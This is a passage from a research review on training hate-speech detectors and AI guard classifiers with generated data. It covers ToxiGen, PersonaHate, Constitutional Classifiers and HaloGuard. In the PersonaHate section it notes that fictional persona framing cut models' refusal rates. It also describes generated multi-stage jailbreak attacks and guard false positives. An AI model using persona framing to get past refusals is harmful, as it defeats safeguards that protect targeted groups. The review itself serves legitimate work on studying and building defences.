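*BARRED* tries to repair doubtful examples before discarding them, and its printed example shows a less obvious loss, since a repair can make a hard case easier. The policy concerned users who repeat the same message, and the generator had to write a harmless conversation in which antonyms gave similar questions different meanings. It produced three questions about how adding or removing parts of a bet changes the payout. One judge model classified all three as the same question. The generator then replaced one with an unrelated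 question about cashing out, which made the case much easier. If the judge models had continued to disagree, the pipeline would eventually have discarded the conversation. These are single pipelines with no unfiltered comparison, so they show what a filter can do but not how much is usually lost.

### Real posts rewritten by a model

Chu and colleagues report the clearest result on the other side. They were concerned that their synthetic material might distort their findings, so they had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from 4chan. The moderation model still flagged 184 of the rewritten posts. The researchers gave those 184 posts and their originals to nine language models, along with the nine harmless tasks, and counted how many tasks produced a harmful response.

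The average number of tasks that produced a harmful response was nearly the same with real and rewritten posts. For GPT-5.2, it was 3.27 out of nine with real posts and 3.20 with rewritten ones. For Qwen3, it was 4.91 and 4.97. The largest gap for any model was about 0.1, and Chu and colleagues found no significant differences. For their purpose, this is good evidence that synthetic wording had little effect on the results.

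The paired test is weak evidence that generated text covers what people write, because people on 4chan had already chosen the content. Each rewritten post was meant to keep the original's meaning as closely as possible, so it kept the same target and kind of abuse. In the forum example, a generator could rewrite the four posts of feigned concern well but never write one unprompted. The paired test would then show no difference, even though a training set written by the same generator without source posts would lack the whole category.

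The way the pairs were selected makes a difference even harder to find. The same moderation model had to flag both versions of every post, which excluded posts that became too mild and real posts that the model could not recognise. The study also measured how chatbots responded, and two posts can lead a chatbot to respond in the same way while differing in length, punctuation or slang, any of which a classifier could use as a shortcut. A stronger test would compare a random sample of real posts with posts generated from a written policy alone, and count the kinds of abuse in each.

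### Evidence from scarce images

*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (Zhang, Hussing et al., 2026) compares altering real images with generating new ones. The researchers started with 362 photographs of simulated injuries on actors and manikins. They expanded each class to 2,000 training images and trained classifiers for five tasks, such as recognising severe bleeding. Some expansion methods used a diffusion model to alter existing photographs. Others sampled new images from a model fitted to the photographs, or prompted a large general image generator. The baseline was AugMix, which applies combinations of simple distortions to real photographs.

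The altered photographs were closer to the real ones in embedding space and tended to help more. When the researchers trained a whole network for each task, the three alteration methods beat AugMix's recall by an average of 3.8 to 6.7 percentage points across the five tasks, while the four methods that generated new images fell below it by an average of 2.2 to 13.7 points. Results varied widely by task. Nearly all of the best method's advantage came from a 32.6-point gain on head injuries, and no generative method of either type beat AugMix consistently. On a larger set of welding images, AugMix reached 80.5% and the best generative method 77.8%.

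The generated images were also too easy to classify. The researchers picked about 50 of the best images from each of several methods and used them to test classifiers trained with real photographs and AugMix. Recall was between 11% and 45% higher on the generated images than on comparable real ones. Many showed a clearly visible wound in good light, without the dirt or awkward angles of the real photographs.

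Text shows signs of the same problem. *BARRED* tested ten models on generated examples and on examples curated by people. In two of its four tasks, all ten were more accurate on the generated examples. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 97% on generated privacy cases and 82% on curated ones. Seven of the ten models had not been trained on the pipeline's data, so familiarity with its style doesn't explain their higher scores, but the judges' removal of disputed cases might. In the other two tasks, some models were more accurate on the generated examples and others on the curated ones.

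The advantage of staying close to real examples probably carries over in part to text, where rewriting a real post is like altering a photograph. But the image generators learned about injuries from a few hundred photographs or relied on general training data with few similar images. Language models are trained on a great deal of abusive text, so they may have more to add when they write posts from scratch. Altering text is also riskier, because changing one verb can change a post's correct label, while changing a photograph's lighting leaves the wound in place. The injury categories were also fixed in advance, with real photographs for each, whereas a forum may have a kind of harassment for which it has no post to rewrite.

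## Experiments that train hate-speech detectors on generated text

Generated text can differ from human writing and still be good training material. The direct test is to train a detector on generated text and test it on posts people wrote. Hate speech suits this test because researchers have published labelled collections from Twitter, Reddit, Gab, YouTube and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, so they can train a detector on one source and test it on another.

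A detector's scores on data from a single source can be badly misleading. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a 2021 review by Yin and Zubiaga, describes two detectors whose macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts) fell by more than 30 points on a different collection of tweets. The original tests were also flawed. One study extracted features from the training and test posts together, and the other duplicated examples of the rare class before splitting the data, so the same post could appear in both the training and test sets. Generated text can leak test data into training in a similar way if the generator was exposed to the test posts.

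A detector may score better after a developer adds generated text because it has more examples to learn from. The data may also be better balanced, since collected posts are mostly harmless while generated sets are often half hateful, and a detector trained on a larger share of hateful posts tends to flag more posts of every kind. Or the new text may contain targets and wordings that the old text lacked, which is the only one of these changes that improves coverage. To isolate its effect, an experiment has to hold constant both the number of examples and the share that is hateful, and few experiments do.

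### Early gains with GPT-2

In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021) used five collections of 6,000 to 53,000 posts, of which 11% to 40% were hateful. For each collection, they fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, an early language model, one on the hateful training posts and one on the harmless ones. A classifier trained on the same collection then discarded about two thirds of the supposedly hateful output. They added as many as 240,000 generated posts, half of them hateful, to the training data and trained three detectors based on the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

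On held-out posts from the same collection, the largest addition raised F1 by an average of 10.1% for BERT, 13.2% for RoBERTa and 3.1% for ALBERT, in relative terms. Most of the improvement came from higher recall. The generated posts also contained hateful terms missing from the originals, such as "barbarians" and "deranged", and repeated terms that the originals used only a few times. Wullach and colleagues believe this larger vocabulary was the main benefit. They doubt the method helps much with sarcasm or implicit hate.

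They also compared generated posts with human-written ones. Adding all the posts from the other four collections, usually about 80,000, raised BERT's F1 by 7.0%. Adding 80,000 generated posts raised it by 11.3%, and even 10,000 raised it by 8.1%, so quantity alone doesn't explain the gain. The balance between hateful and non-hateful posts might, because only about 13% to 22% of the added human posts were hateful, compared with 50% of the generated ones. The generated posts also imitated the collection used to test the detector, while the human posts came from other collections with different definitions of hate. A fairer comparison would have repeated the test collection's own hateful posts until they made up half of the training data.

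The balance problem is clearest when the test posts come from a new source. *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling* (2020), an earlier study by the same group, found that recall fell sharply on collections the detector had not been trained on and recovered when the training data included generated text. In the 2021 experiments, BERT trained on four collections and tested on the fifth, a set of tweets from the SemEval competition, had a recall of 43.7%. Adding the generated posts to the training data raised recall to 93.1% and F1 from 52.8 to 65.9, but lowered precision from 66.8% to 51.0%.

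About 40% of the SemEval posts are hateful, so these figures imply that the false positive rate rose from roughly 14% to 60%. A detector that flagged every post would have an F1 of 57.1, higher than that of the detector trained without generated data. The hateful share of the training set had risen from about 13% to around 40%, which by itself would make a detector flag more posts. Lowering the original detector's threshold might have achieved much of the improvement without any new text.

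Other results look less like the effect of a changed threshold. On tweets from the Waseem collection, BERT's recall rose from 82.4% to 84.7% and its precision from 92.8% to 94.0%. BERT's F1 also rose by about five points on each of the Founta and Stormfront collections. The apparent loss on the fifth collection, Davidson, means little because the printed baselines are identical to those from training on Davidson itself, which is probably a copying error.

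### Implicit hate and subjective labels

Posts without slurs or swear words are harder to collect by keyword, and Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write them for *ToxiGen*. For each of 13 minority groups, they gathered 20 to 50 example sentences per label (toxic or benign), showed the model a sample and had it write similar ones. This produced 274,186 statements, about half intended as toxic and 98.2% free of explicit profanity. Each group had roughly equal numbers of toxic and benign statements, so that a detector could not treat the mention of a group as evidence of hate.

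For 14,174 of the statements, a method called ALICE also steered GPT-3 against an existing toxicity classifier. ALICE chooses each next word by adding, with equal weight, the language model's log-probability for the word and the classifier's log-probability for the wrong label on the text so far. A toxic prompt therefore leads to text that the classifier labels benign, and a benign prompt leads to text that it labels toxic.

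Fine-tuning on both kinds of generated text improved an existing detector, HateBERT, on all three human-written test sets. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on Social Bias Frames, from 0.60 to 0.67 on the Implicit Hate Corpus and from 0.47 to 0.66 on DynaHate. On human-checked statements from ToxiGen itself, it rose from 0.57 to 0.96, so testing only on generated text would have greatly overstated how well the detector handled human-written text. The gains on human-written text are still useful evidence, but the experiment did not compare the generated text with an equal quantity of additional human-written posts.

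Hartvigsen and colleagues compared ALICE with ordinary sampling, using training sets of equal size. Neither was consistently better, and their AUROCs on human-written tests never differed by more than 0.05. Wrong labels may have held ALICE back, because steering text towards a classifier's blind spot can make it harmless. For training, each statement was given the label of its prompt, but annotators agreed with that label for only 40.3% of the ALICE statements from toxic prompts, against 67.7% for ordinary sampling.

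Even when the instructions are correct, people often disagree about what is hateful. All three annotators agreed on only 55% of the ToxiGen test statements. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) examined how such subjectivity affects the value of generated data. They ranked ten classification tasks by having crowd workers pick the more objective task in each pair. They then trained detectors on either real texts or the same number of texts from GPT-3.5.

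Li and colleagues found that replacing real training texts with generated ones lowered BERT's macro F1 by 6.0 points on sorting news by topic, the most objective of their ten tasks, and by 41.0 points on recognising humour, among the most subjective. Showing the generator a few real examples reduced the loss on humour to 10.1 points, but the loss on sarcasm was still 26.3 points. On ironic tweets, however, data generated from examples gave a score 9.3 points higher than real data did. Within a task, models trained on generated text did better on items about which annotators agreed. None of the tasks was hate-speech detection, so the study gives reason to expect difficulty with disputed hate speech but does not measure it.

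### Edits by people and by models

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) kept the size and balance of the training data fixed. They trained detectors of sexism and hate speech either on original posts alone or on a mixture of originals and edited versions with the opposite label. The edits replaced some of the original posts, so a better score could not come from having more data. People wrote one set of edits, and three models wrote the others: ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 built for such edits.

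Training on human edits lowered performance on posts from the original source but raised it on nearly all the outside test sets. This would be expected if the detector had stopped relying on features peculiar to one collection. ChatGPT's edits came a close second, while detectors trained on edits by Flan-T5 or Polyjuice did poorly on outside data. Of the trained sexism detectors, the one trained on a mixture of human and automatic edits did best.

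The weaker models' edits often failed to change a post's true label. In a post expressing dislike of female engineering teachers, Polyjuice replaced "engineering" with "managers", which left the sexism intact, but the pipeline labeled the result harmless. Joshi and He described a theoretical problem in which correct edits change too few of the useful features. These mislabeled edits also taught the detector wrong answers. Sen and colleagues deliberately left the automatic labels unchecked to measure what a fully automatic pipeline would achieve, but they recommend that people check such labels.

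### Languages with little labelled data

Generated text could help most in languages with few labelled posts, even though developers there have the fewest examples to guide generation. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* tested synthetic posts in Hindi and Vietnamese with a multilingual version of BERT. Every training set had 450 harmless posts, and the baseline had 100 real hateful ones. The researchers then added equal numbers of either real or synthetic hateful posts, so the comparison controls for training-set size and the balance of hateful to harmless posts.

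They produced the synthetic posts in three ways. First, they translated hateful English posts directly. Second, they removed the names of people and groups before translating, then inserted names and insults chosen by native speakers. Third, they showed BLOOM, a multilingual language model, five posts in the target language and had it write a sixth. The table gives macro F1, averaged over three runs, when the training set had 300 hateful posts.

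| Hateful posts in training | Hindi | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real (baseline) | 84.46 | 64.29 |
| 300 real | 87.71 | 67.44 |
| 100 real, 200 translated | 85.80 | 62.48 |
| 100 real, 200 translated with local names | 85.06 | 62.26 |
| 100 real, 200 from BLOOM | 85.25 | 63.74 |

Across all the quantities tested, 17 of 21 synthetic mixtures beat the Hindi baseline, though by at most about 1.5 points. Only one of 21 beat the Vietnamese baseline. Some of these differences are probably noise, because adding real Vietnamese posts did not always help either. With 450 of them, the score was 63.31, below the baseline. But in Hindi, real posts beat every kind of synthetic post at every quantity.

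The loss was larger on Hindi posts from another source, which mixed Hindi and English. The baseline detector's macro F1 on these posts was only 50.81. Adding translated posts, with or without local names, lowered it to between 41 and 46, even for those that had slightly helped on familiar data. With BLOOM's posts, it stayed between 50.91 and 51.95.

The detector may have learned to treat the inserted names themselves as a sign of hate. The Vietnamese list had 26 target groups and 13 individuals, and the pipeline put its names only into hateful posts. When the researchers measured which words drove the detector's decisions, names and other listed terms accounted for 59% of the influence of the top 20 words, compared with 13% with plain translation. They took this as a sign that the method conveys local context, but a detector that simply associated the names with hate would show the same pattern.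 F1 in Vietnamese was also usually lower with the names than without them. Inserting the same names into harmless posts would have tested this explanation. The generators in these experiments are old and small by current standards, so the losses may not recur with newer ones.

### A large pipeline built on personas

More recently, researchers have had much better generators and can ask them directly for variety. For *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues used 2,285 personas, which they selected from their pool of 457,000 by farthest-point sampling. For the 4chan part of the pool, they took posts longer than 500 characters that an automatic tool had scored highly for attacks on identity. They then asked GPT-4o to describe the likely author of each post and removed near-duplicates.

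The eight generators wrote the personas' views of the 34 identity groups as short monologues for a supposed novel. The fictional persona made models refuse less often. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of direct requests and 29.5% of those with a persona, while Claude 3 Haiku refused 100% of direct requests and 87.7% of those with a persona.

The pipeline produced 791,283 usable texts. Six automatic judges voted on each one, and a text was labelled hateful if it received at least four votes for hate. In a check of 400 texts, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the automatic label 87.0% of the time, and agreement was 98.2% where the annotators were unanimous. Most borderline texts were labelled harmless. About one in eight of the texts labelled harmless had received two or three votes for hate, so the detector learned to classify such texts as harmless. The final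 training set has 67,452 texts, half of them hateful.

### Results on human-written and generated benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on four benchmarks. HateXplain, Davidson and Measuring Hate Speech contain social-media posts written by people. HateBenchSet contains text generated by language models and covers the same 34 identity groups as the training set, so doing well on it is weaker evidence that a detector works on human writing. The last column of the table excludes HateBenchSet.

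| Detector | Average F1 before | After training on PersonaHate | Change on all four benchmarks | Change on the three human-written ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.9 | 78.7 | +30.8 | +39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 78.4 | +7.7 | +7.7 |
| Detoxify-BERT | 71.1 | 75.4 | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 75.2 | 77.3 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 78.5 | 79.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The gains for LFTW-RoBERTa and Cardiff-RoBERTa depend on the generated benchmark, but the gain for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model, does not. Both RoBERTa models had already been trained on human-labelled hate speech, and the generated data did not improve their average performance on human writing. It did change their results on individual datasets. LFTW-RoBERTa gained 4.1 points on Measuring Hate Speech and lost 3.2 on HateXplain, and Cardiff-RoBERTa lost 6.2 on Davidson.

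The simplest interpretation is that generated text can replace labelled hate speech when a model hasn't been trained on any, but adds much less when it has already been trained on a lot. Even for Llama, the experiment doesn't show that generated text is as good as human-written text, because nobody fine-tuned the same model on 67,000 human-written posts. Some of the improvement may come from learning the task's format and definition. Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model, rose from an average F1 of 9.1 to 67.4, which suggests that it hardly ever answered "hateful" before training.

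Zhang and colleagues also trained DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained text model with 184 million parameters and no previous training on hate speech. It averaged 73.7 on the three human-written benchmarks, compared with 78.4 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which was given only a prompt. That is a good result for a model small enough to check 520 posts a second on one processor.

Two choices make the benchmarks less demanding than they look. The researchers removed posts labelled "offensive" from the collections that had such a category, which left 5,593 of Davidson's 24,783 posts. This probably removed many borderline cases between rudeness and hate. The researchers also chose the four-vote threshold because it gave the best F1 on HateXplain, which they then used as a test set.

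In a further experiment, they generated 540 labelled examples about six newer topics, including vaccines, masks and the war in Ukraine. Fine-tuning on these raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 from 61.0 to 76.7 on a benchmark of those topics, and Cardiff-RoBERTa's from 61.1 to 72.7. The gains can't be explained by the volume of data, because there were so few examples. The balance of hateful and non-hateful examples is harder to rule out as the explanation, since half the new examples were hateful and F1 alone doesn't show whether the detectors got better at recognising hate speech or just flagged more posts.

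### Variety at a fixed size

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that variety matters. They trained DeBERTa-v3 on label-balanced samples of equal size and changed only the number of generators or identity groups. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Training examples | Generators | Identity groups | Average F1, four benchmarks | Average F1, three human-written ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
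| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5 | 58.1 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 70.8 | 65.9 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 72.6 | 67.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 34 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 76.4 | 72.3 |

Going from one generator to eight added 7.7 points on human-written posts at the smaller size and 5.0 at the larger. Adding identity groups gave smaller gains of 1.8 and 2.8 points. Raising the number of examples from 2,000 to 67,000, with all generators and groups, added about six points. Using several generators therefore helped roughly as much as a thirtyfold increase in data, at least when starting from 2,000 texts about a single group.

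These figures need some caution because the paper's running text gives different averages for the same runs, though in the same order. The paper also attributes a gain of 10.2 points to group coverage, but that comparison increases the number of examples from 2,000 to 10,000 as well as the number of groups from one to 34. With size held fixed, the gain on all four benchmarks was about two points. More variety did not always raise scores. A set of 20,000 examples from eight generators and ten groups scored 74.3, while a set of 10,000 examples about five groups scored 76.4. Which groups a developer includes may matter more than how many.

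Using eight generators could also give a detector a shortcut. The judges called 18.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's texts hateful but only 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. If the balanced set drew at random from each label, about four in five of its GPT-4o-mini texts would be harmless, and a detector could learn to treat that model's style as a sign that a text is harmless. The improvement on human-written posts suggests that the benefits outweighed this effect. Balancing the labels within each generator's texts might have produced a larger improvement.

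Zhang and colleagues did not run such a test on personas, the feature that gives the pipeline its name. They showed that personas make the output more diverse and reduce refusals, but they did not train a detector on an equal number of texts written without personas, so the effect of personas on detection is unknown.

### The groups that detectors handle worst

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training a detector on more examples about a group it handled badly improved its detection of hate against that group, but training on the full dataset helped more. They took 12 groups on which Qwen-2.5-0.5B did badly and trained a separate detector for each, using about 2,000 examples. Average F1 rose from 28.1 to 55.6. A single detector trained on all 67,000 examples reached 79.9 and beat the specialised detector for every group.

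They conclude that broad coverage helps weak groups more than concentrated training does, but the full set was more than thirty times as large, so the comparison can't establish that. The specialised detectors for Christians and men improved by only 4.1 and 2.6 points, while training on the full set brought gains of 52.8 and 46.0. Because the full set contained no more than about 2,000 examples about any one group, these results do show that examples about other groups are useful. Much of what Qwen lacked was evidently general knowledge of the task. A fair comparison would train both detectors on 2,000 examples, one set about a single group and the other spread over all 34. It would then test them on human-written posts about the weak group, rather than on HateBenchSet, the generated benchmark used for all the scores here.

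Performance varied among the 12 groups even though each had the same number of training examples. After training on the full set, F1 was lowest for Asian people (67.1) and gay people (68.0) and highest for immigrants (87.9). Becker and colleagues' labelling model had also done poorly on texts about Asian people, so the test texts or their labels may be part of the cause.

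## Experiments on which synthetic data improves guard models

In most of the hate-speech experiments, researchers added all the generated text to the training data at once, so it was hard to tell which part had helped. Developers of guard models can more easily test parts of their data separately, because they generate it from a written policy and know which entry each example belongs to. The most informative results of this kind come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained guards on data generated from lists of harmful and harmless topics, then retrained them with some of the data missing.

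### From lists of topics to training data

One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer. Both looked only for information that could help someone make or use chemical weapons, although an earlier prototype had a broader scope. The developers wrote a list of harmful topics and a list of harmless ones, which together they call a constitution. The harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list covers ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and school laboratory work; everyday topics unrelated to chemistry; and harms outside chemistry, such as phishing and forged identity documents, which the classifiers were not meant to detect.

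A helpful-only model writes prompts for the listed topics, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each prompt, and another model removes refusals. The developers then apply transformations, including translation, paraphrase, changes to the instructions that precede a conversation, known jailbreak styles, and combinations of these. A transformation should change a text's form but not its meaning. The training set also includes a fixed pool of harmless prompts and answers collected from contractors.

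Training on both harmful and harmless answers matters most for the classifier that reads answers. It scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so that the system can stop a harmful answer midway. In training, every partial answer gets the label of the complete answer, so an innocuous introduction to a harmful answer is labeled harmful. Without harmless answers to similar prompts, the classifier could learn to treat such introductions as a sign of harm.

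### How harmless topics raise recall

Sharma and colleagues ran an ablation to see what the data generated from the harmless list contributes. They retrained the classifier without any of that data but kept the contractors' pool. They measured robustness as the share of attacks that a classifier catches when its threshold keeps false positives within a fixed limit. They report that including the harmless-topic data improved robustness by over 40%, but don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase.

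Training a classifier on harmless examples can help it catch harmful texts because developers may then be able to lower the threshold without exceeding the false positive rate they allow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they allow a rate of 5%, and a classifier trained without harmless chemistry scores 5% of the harmless test prompts above 0.9. The threshold then has to be 0.9, and attacks that score 0.8 get through. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the scores of those prompts enough, the threshold can drop to 0.5, and the classifier catches the same attacks even though their scores haven't changed. Sharma and colleagues give a similar explanation for their result.

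The fixed limit on false positives makes this experiment more informative than many of the hate-speech studies, because a classifier gains little by flagging more of everything. But the ablation also made the training set smaller, and Sharma and colleagues don't mention replacing the removed texts, so the improvement may come from both better coverage and more data.

They then removed one group of harmless topics at a time. Every removal clearly hurt performance, especially for the classifier that reads answers, and no single group mattered most to both classifiers. Removing ordinary chemistry did not do far more damage than removing other groups, even though it supplies the hard negatives, which share vocabulary with the harmful list. Everyday topics mattered too, even though the contractors' pool stayed in the training set. The experiment can't rank the groups precisely, because they differ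 in size and each removal also cut the amount of data.

The difference between the prototype and the later system is harder to interpret as evidence for harmless topics. The prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, while the later classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The later system had a much larger list of harmless topics, but it also had more training data, more transformations, better training settings and new thresholds, and it covered a different set of harms.

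### More data and more transformations

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers on subsets of their data. At a fixed false positive rate, classifiers trained on more data caught a substantially larger share of attacks. This shows that more data helps, but it does not separate the effect of quantity from that of coverage, because a larger sample from a long list of topics also tends to include more of the rare ones.

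Adding transformations also generally helped. Sharma and colleagues ran this experiment with a quarter of the reference amount of training text. If the amount stayed the same throughout, as their description suggests, this is the closest they come to testing variety by itself. However, the transformations vary a request's language and wrapping, not its content. The result therefore supports covering more styles of attack but does not show how much a guard gains from covering more kinds of harm.

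The starting model affects how much a classifier learns from the same data. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same data and training settings. The version with no safety or helpfulness training produced the best classifiers. They suggest that the other versions had already learned broader definitions of harm, such as treating all discussion of explosives as harmful, which conflicted with the narrower policy. Comparing guards built on different models may therefore be a poor way to compare their training data.

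### When generated attacks make a guard worse

For the prototype, the developers also had a language model write attacks by outlining a long conversation in stages and then filling in each stage. An attack counted as successful if it drew a harmful answer from the target system. Many such answers had little to do with the harmful question the attack was meant to address, and training on these loosely relevant attacks lowered the classifiers' performance. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the attacks had only added noise.

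To address this, the developers compared each answer with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough. Training on everything that passed the earlier checks had also produced classifiers that blocked too many harmless prompts. To balance the attacks, the developers added a nearly equal number of harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans a weapon. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training examples.

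In this form, the extra data improved the prototype, but the developers left it out of the later system because preliminary experiments showed that the added harmless questions were too similar to topics on the harmful list. Hard negatives help a classifier learn where the boundary is only if their labels are right. If a question just beyond the boundary is labeled harmless, the classifier learns the wrong boundary. Hartvigsen and colleagues had a similar problem when they steered GPT-3 against a classifier and annotators disagreed with many of the resulting labels.

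These findings should carry less weight than the ablations of harmless topics, because Sharma and colleagues give no figures for them and acknowledge that they did not test all their practical advice in controlled experiments. The findings also concern label quality and relevance more than coverage. Filtering out irrelevant attacks leaves fewer examples, so the improvement after filtering can't come from having more data.

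### False positives in advanced chemistry

The later system's low false positive rate on ordinary conversations hid a much higher rate in one specialised area.

| Harmless text | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Random conversations on Claude's website | 0.38% |
| Users' chemistry questions from WildChat, an archive of real chats | 3.4% |
| MMLU chemistry (school and university exam questions) | 1.50% |
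| GPQA chemistry (graduate-level questions) | 26.05% |

The figures for the two sets of conversations count what the classifiers blocked beyond what the model itself refused. The classifiers could block about one in four of a chemist's graduate-level questions, but the average user would hardly notice the classifiers.

A gap in the harmless list could explain this. Most of the list's chemistry entries cover household products, food, school lessons and common industrial processes. Advanced synthesis and reaction mechanisms would then appear in training mainly in harmful examples, so the classifier could learn to treat technical difficulty as a sign of harm. Sharma and colleagues instead attribute the problem mainly to the classifiers' limited capability, because larger classifiers made fewer false positives on these questions at the same level of robustness.

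The two explanations could both be true, since a larger model may be better at judging a kind of question that its training data lacks. Preliminary experiments give some support to the coverage explanation. The developers identified harmless categories that an earlier classifier tended to block, added them to the list and retrained the classifier, and false positives then fell. Adding graduate-level harmless questions and retesting on GPQA, with the classifier's size and the amount of data fixed, would show how much of the 26% comes from gaps in the list.

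### A harmless counterpart for every harm

*HaloGuard 1.0* applies the same approach to 46 policy files and centres its design on hard negatives, which are harmless prompts close to a particular harm. Of its 1.26 million records, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are hard negatives, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless prompts. The ordinary prompts are meant to prevent false alarms on everyday traffic, which hard negatives alone might not do.

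For each harmful subcategory, the policy files list the words it shares with legitimate uses and the legitimate uses most easily confused with it. In a single call, a generator writes a harmful prompt and a legitimate counterpart, both in the style of a real prompt. The counterpart has one of nine legitimate purposes, including legal, historical, journalistic and clinical ones. The pipeline applies the same disguises, such as role-play, to both prompts so that a disguise does not predict the label. All versions and translations of a pair go into the same set, either training or test.

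The nine purposes could become a shortcut for the classifier. The specification for each counterpart names four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or datasets. If these names often appear in the generated text, the classifier may learn that a prompt citing a statute is harmless. This would be a version of the problem Joshi and He described, where editors change labels in only a few ways. The pipeline also puts educational and research pretexts on harmful prompts, which should weaken the shortcut, but the developers do not test whether it remains.

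The smaller of the two HaloGuard models, with 0.8 billion parameters, has a reported average F1 of 90.9, a false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% on seven public benchmarks. The best rival in the comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen, has 7 billion parameters and averaged 87.0. The figures for the 4-billion-parameter HaloGuard model are less certain, because one table gives a false positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7%, while another gives 3.5% and 9.6%.

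The style examples came partly from the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks, which may have helped the smaller model. Its lead over PolyGuard-Qwen averages about 4.5 points on those four benchmarks and 3.2 points on the other three, where all of the lead comes from OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Familiarity with the benchmarks' style therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the lead.

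*HaloGuard 1.0* reports no training run without the counterparts, so these results don't establish that the counterparts caused the improvement. HaloGuard and its rivals also differ in their starting models, policies, languages and amounts of data. The ablation by Sharma and colleagues is more direct evidence, and it suggests that distant harmless topics matter as well as close ones. To test the pairing, a developer could train three guards on the same harmful prompts and equal numbers of harmless ones. The harmless prompts would be matched counterparts for the first guard, unmatched prompts on the same topics for the second, and prompts on unrelated topics for the third. Comparing the first two guards would isolate the effect of matching.

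### Whether the remaining misses are benchmark errors

HaloGuard's developers argue that most of the apparent misses are mistakes in the benchmarks. They reviewed 1,420 of the model's errors and classified 731 as wrong benchmark labels, 648 as real errors and 41 as unclear. They judged the label wrong for 77% of the prompts labeled harmful that the model classified as safe, and for 3% of the prompts labeled safe that the model flagged. After correcting the labels, they put the smaller model's miss rate at 3.1% instead of 9.5%.

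Their examples make the claim plausible. The benchmark prompts labeled harmful include a request for a joke about men and one for twenty paraphrases of "I hate you". But the reviewers judged every case against HaloGuard's own policy, and the report does not identify them or describe an independent check. A label may be correct under a benchmark's stricter policy but wrong under HaloGuard's. The classifier was trained to agree with HaloGuard's policy, so reviewers applying that policy will tend to side with the classifier in these cases.

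A more basic problem is that the review covered only the classifier's errors. If benchmarks often label harmless prompts as harmful, the classifier has probably flagged some of those prompts too. Those flags count as correct detections, so they were not reviewed.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless, and a classifier misses 95 of the first group and wrongly flags 43 of the second. If 73 of the misses are harmless prompts that were mislabelled, correcting only those labels lowers the false positive rate from 4.3% to 4.0%, because the number of harmless prompts grows while the number of false positives stays the same. But if 5% of the 905 prompts it flagged in the first group are also mislabelled, correcting those too adds 45 false positives and raises the rate to 7.9%. The 5% is invented, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

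The developers call their corrected figures conservative because they had not reviewed every error. That would be true if all the labels that matched the model's answers were correct. For a fair correction, independent reviewers would judge a random sample of all the prompts without knowing the benchmark's label or the model's answer.

### False alarms that a balanced list did not prevent

HaloGuard's list covers every policy in 46 languages. But in the developers' multilingual evaluation, the smaller model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 22.1% in English. Translating harmless prompts as well as harmful ones reduced the early version's bias against non-Latin scripts but did not remove it.

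The developers attribute these errors to coverage and say that Indic and Southeast Asian languages have the smallest shares of harmful examples, at 28.7% and 30.1%. But their own figures show smaller shares for East Asian languages (25.4%) and the European group (26.7%), which had false positive rates of only 22.5% and 16.2%. A shortage of harmful examples would also be likelier to cause missed harms than false alarms.

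The amount of data doesn't explain the difference either, since Indic, Southeast Asian and European languages each average about 1.3% to 1.4% of the records. The choice of translator doesn't explain it, because one model translated both the Indic and East Asian texts, and another translated both the Southeast Asian and European ones. Translation quality could still vary by language, and the starting model may know some languages much better than others. Whatever the cause, a count of records by language and label would not have revealed the problem.

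### Steering by position in embedding space

A list is one way to spread generated examples over a target. Rad and colleagues also used positions in an embedding space. They added up the embeddings of the tokens in an existing prompt to get a target vector, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a prompt from that vector and a category name. The training loss was

loss = cross-entropy + α × Σᵢ wᵢ‖t − eᵢ‖,

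where t is the target vector, eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th generated token, and the weights wᵢ are largest for the tokens nearest to the target. Cross-entropy rewards the model for reproducing the training text, and the extra term for generating tokens close to the target. They set α to 3 after trying six values. Using the average of the generated embeddings instead had led the model to write very short texts.

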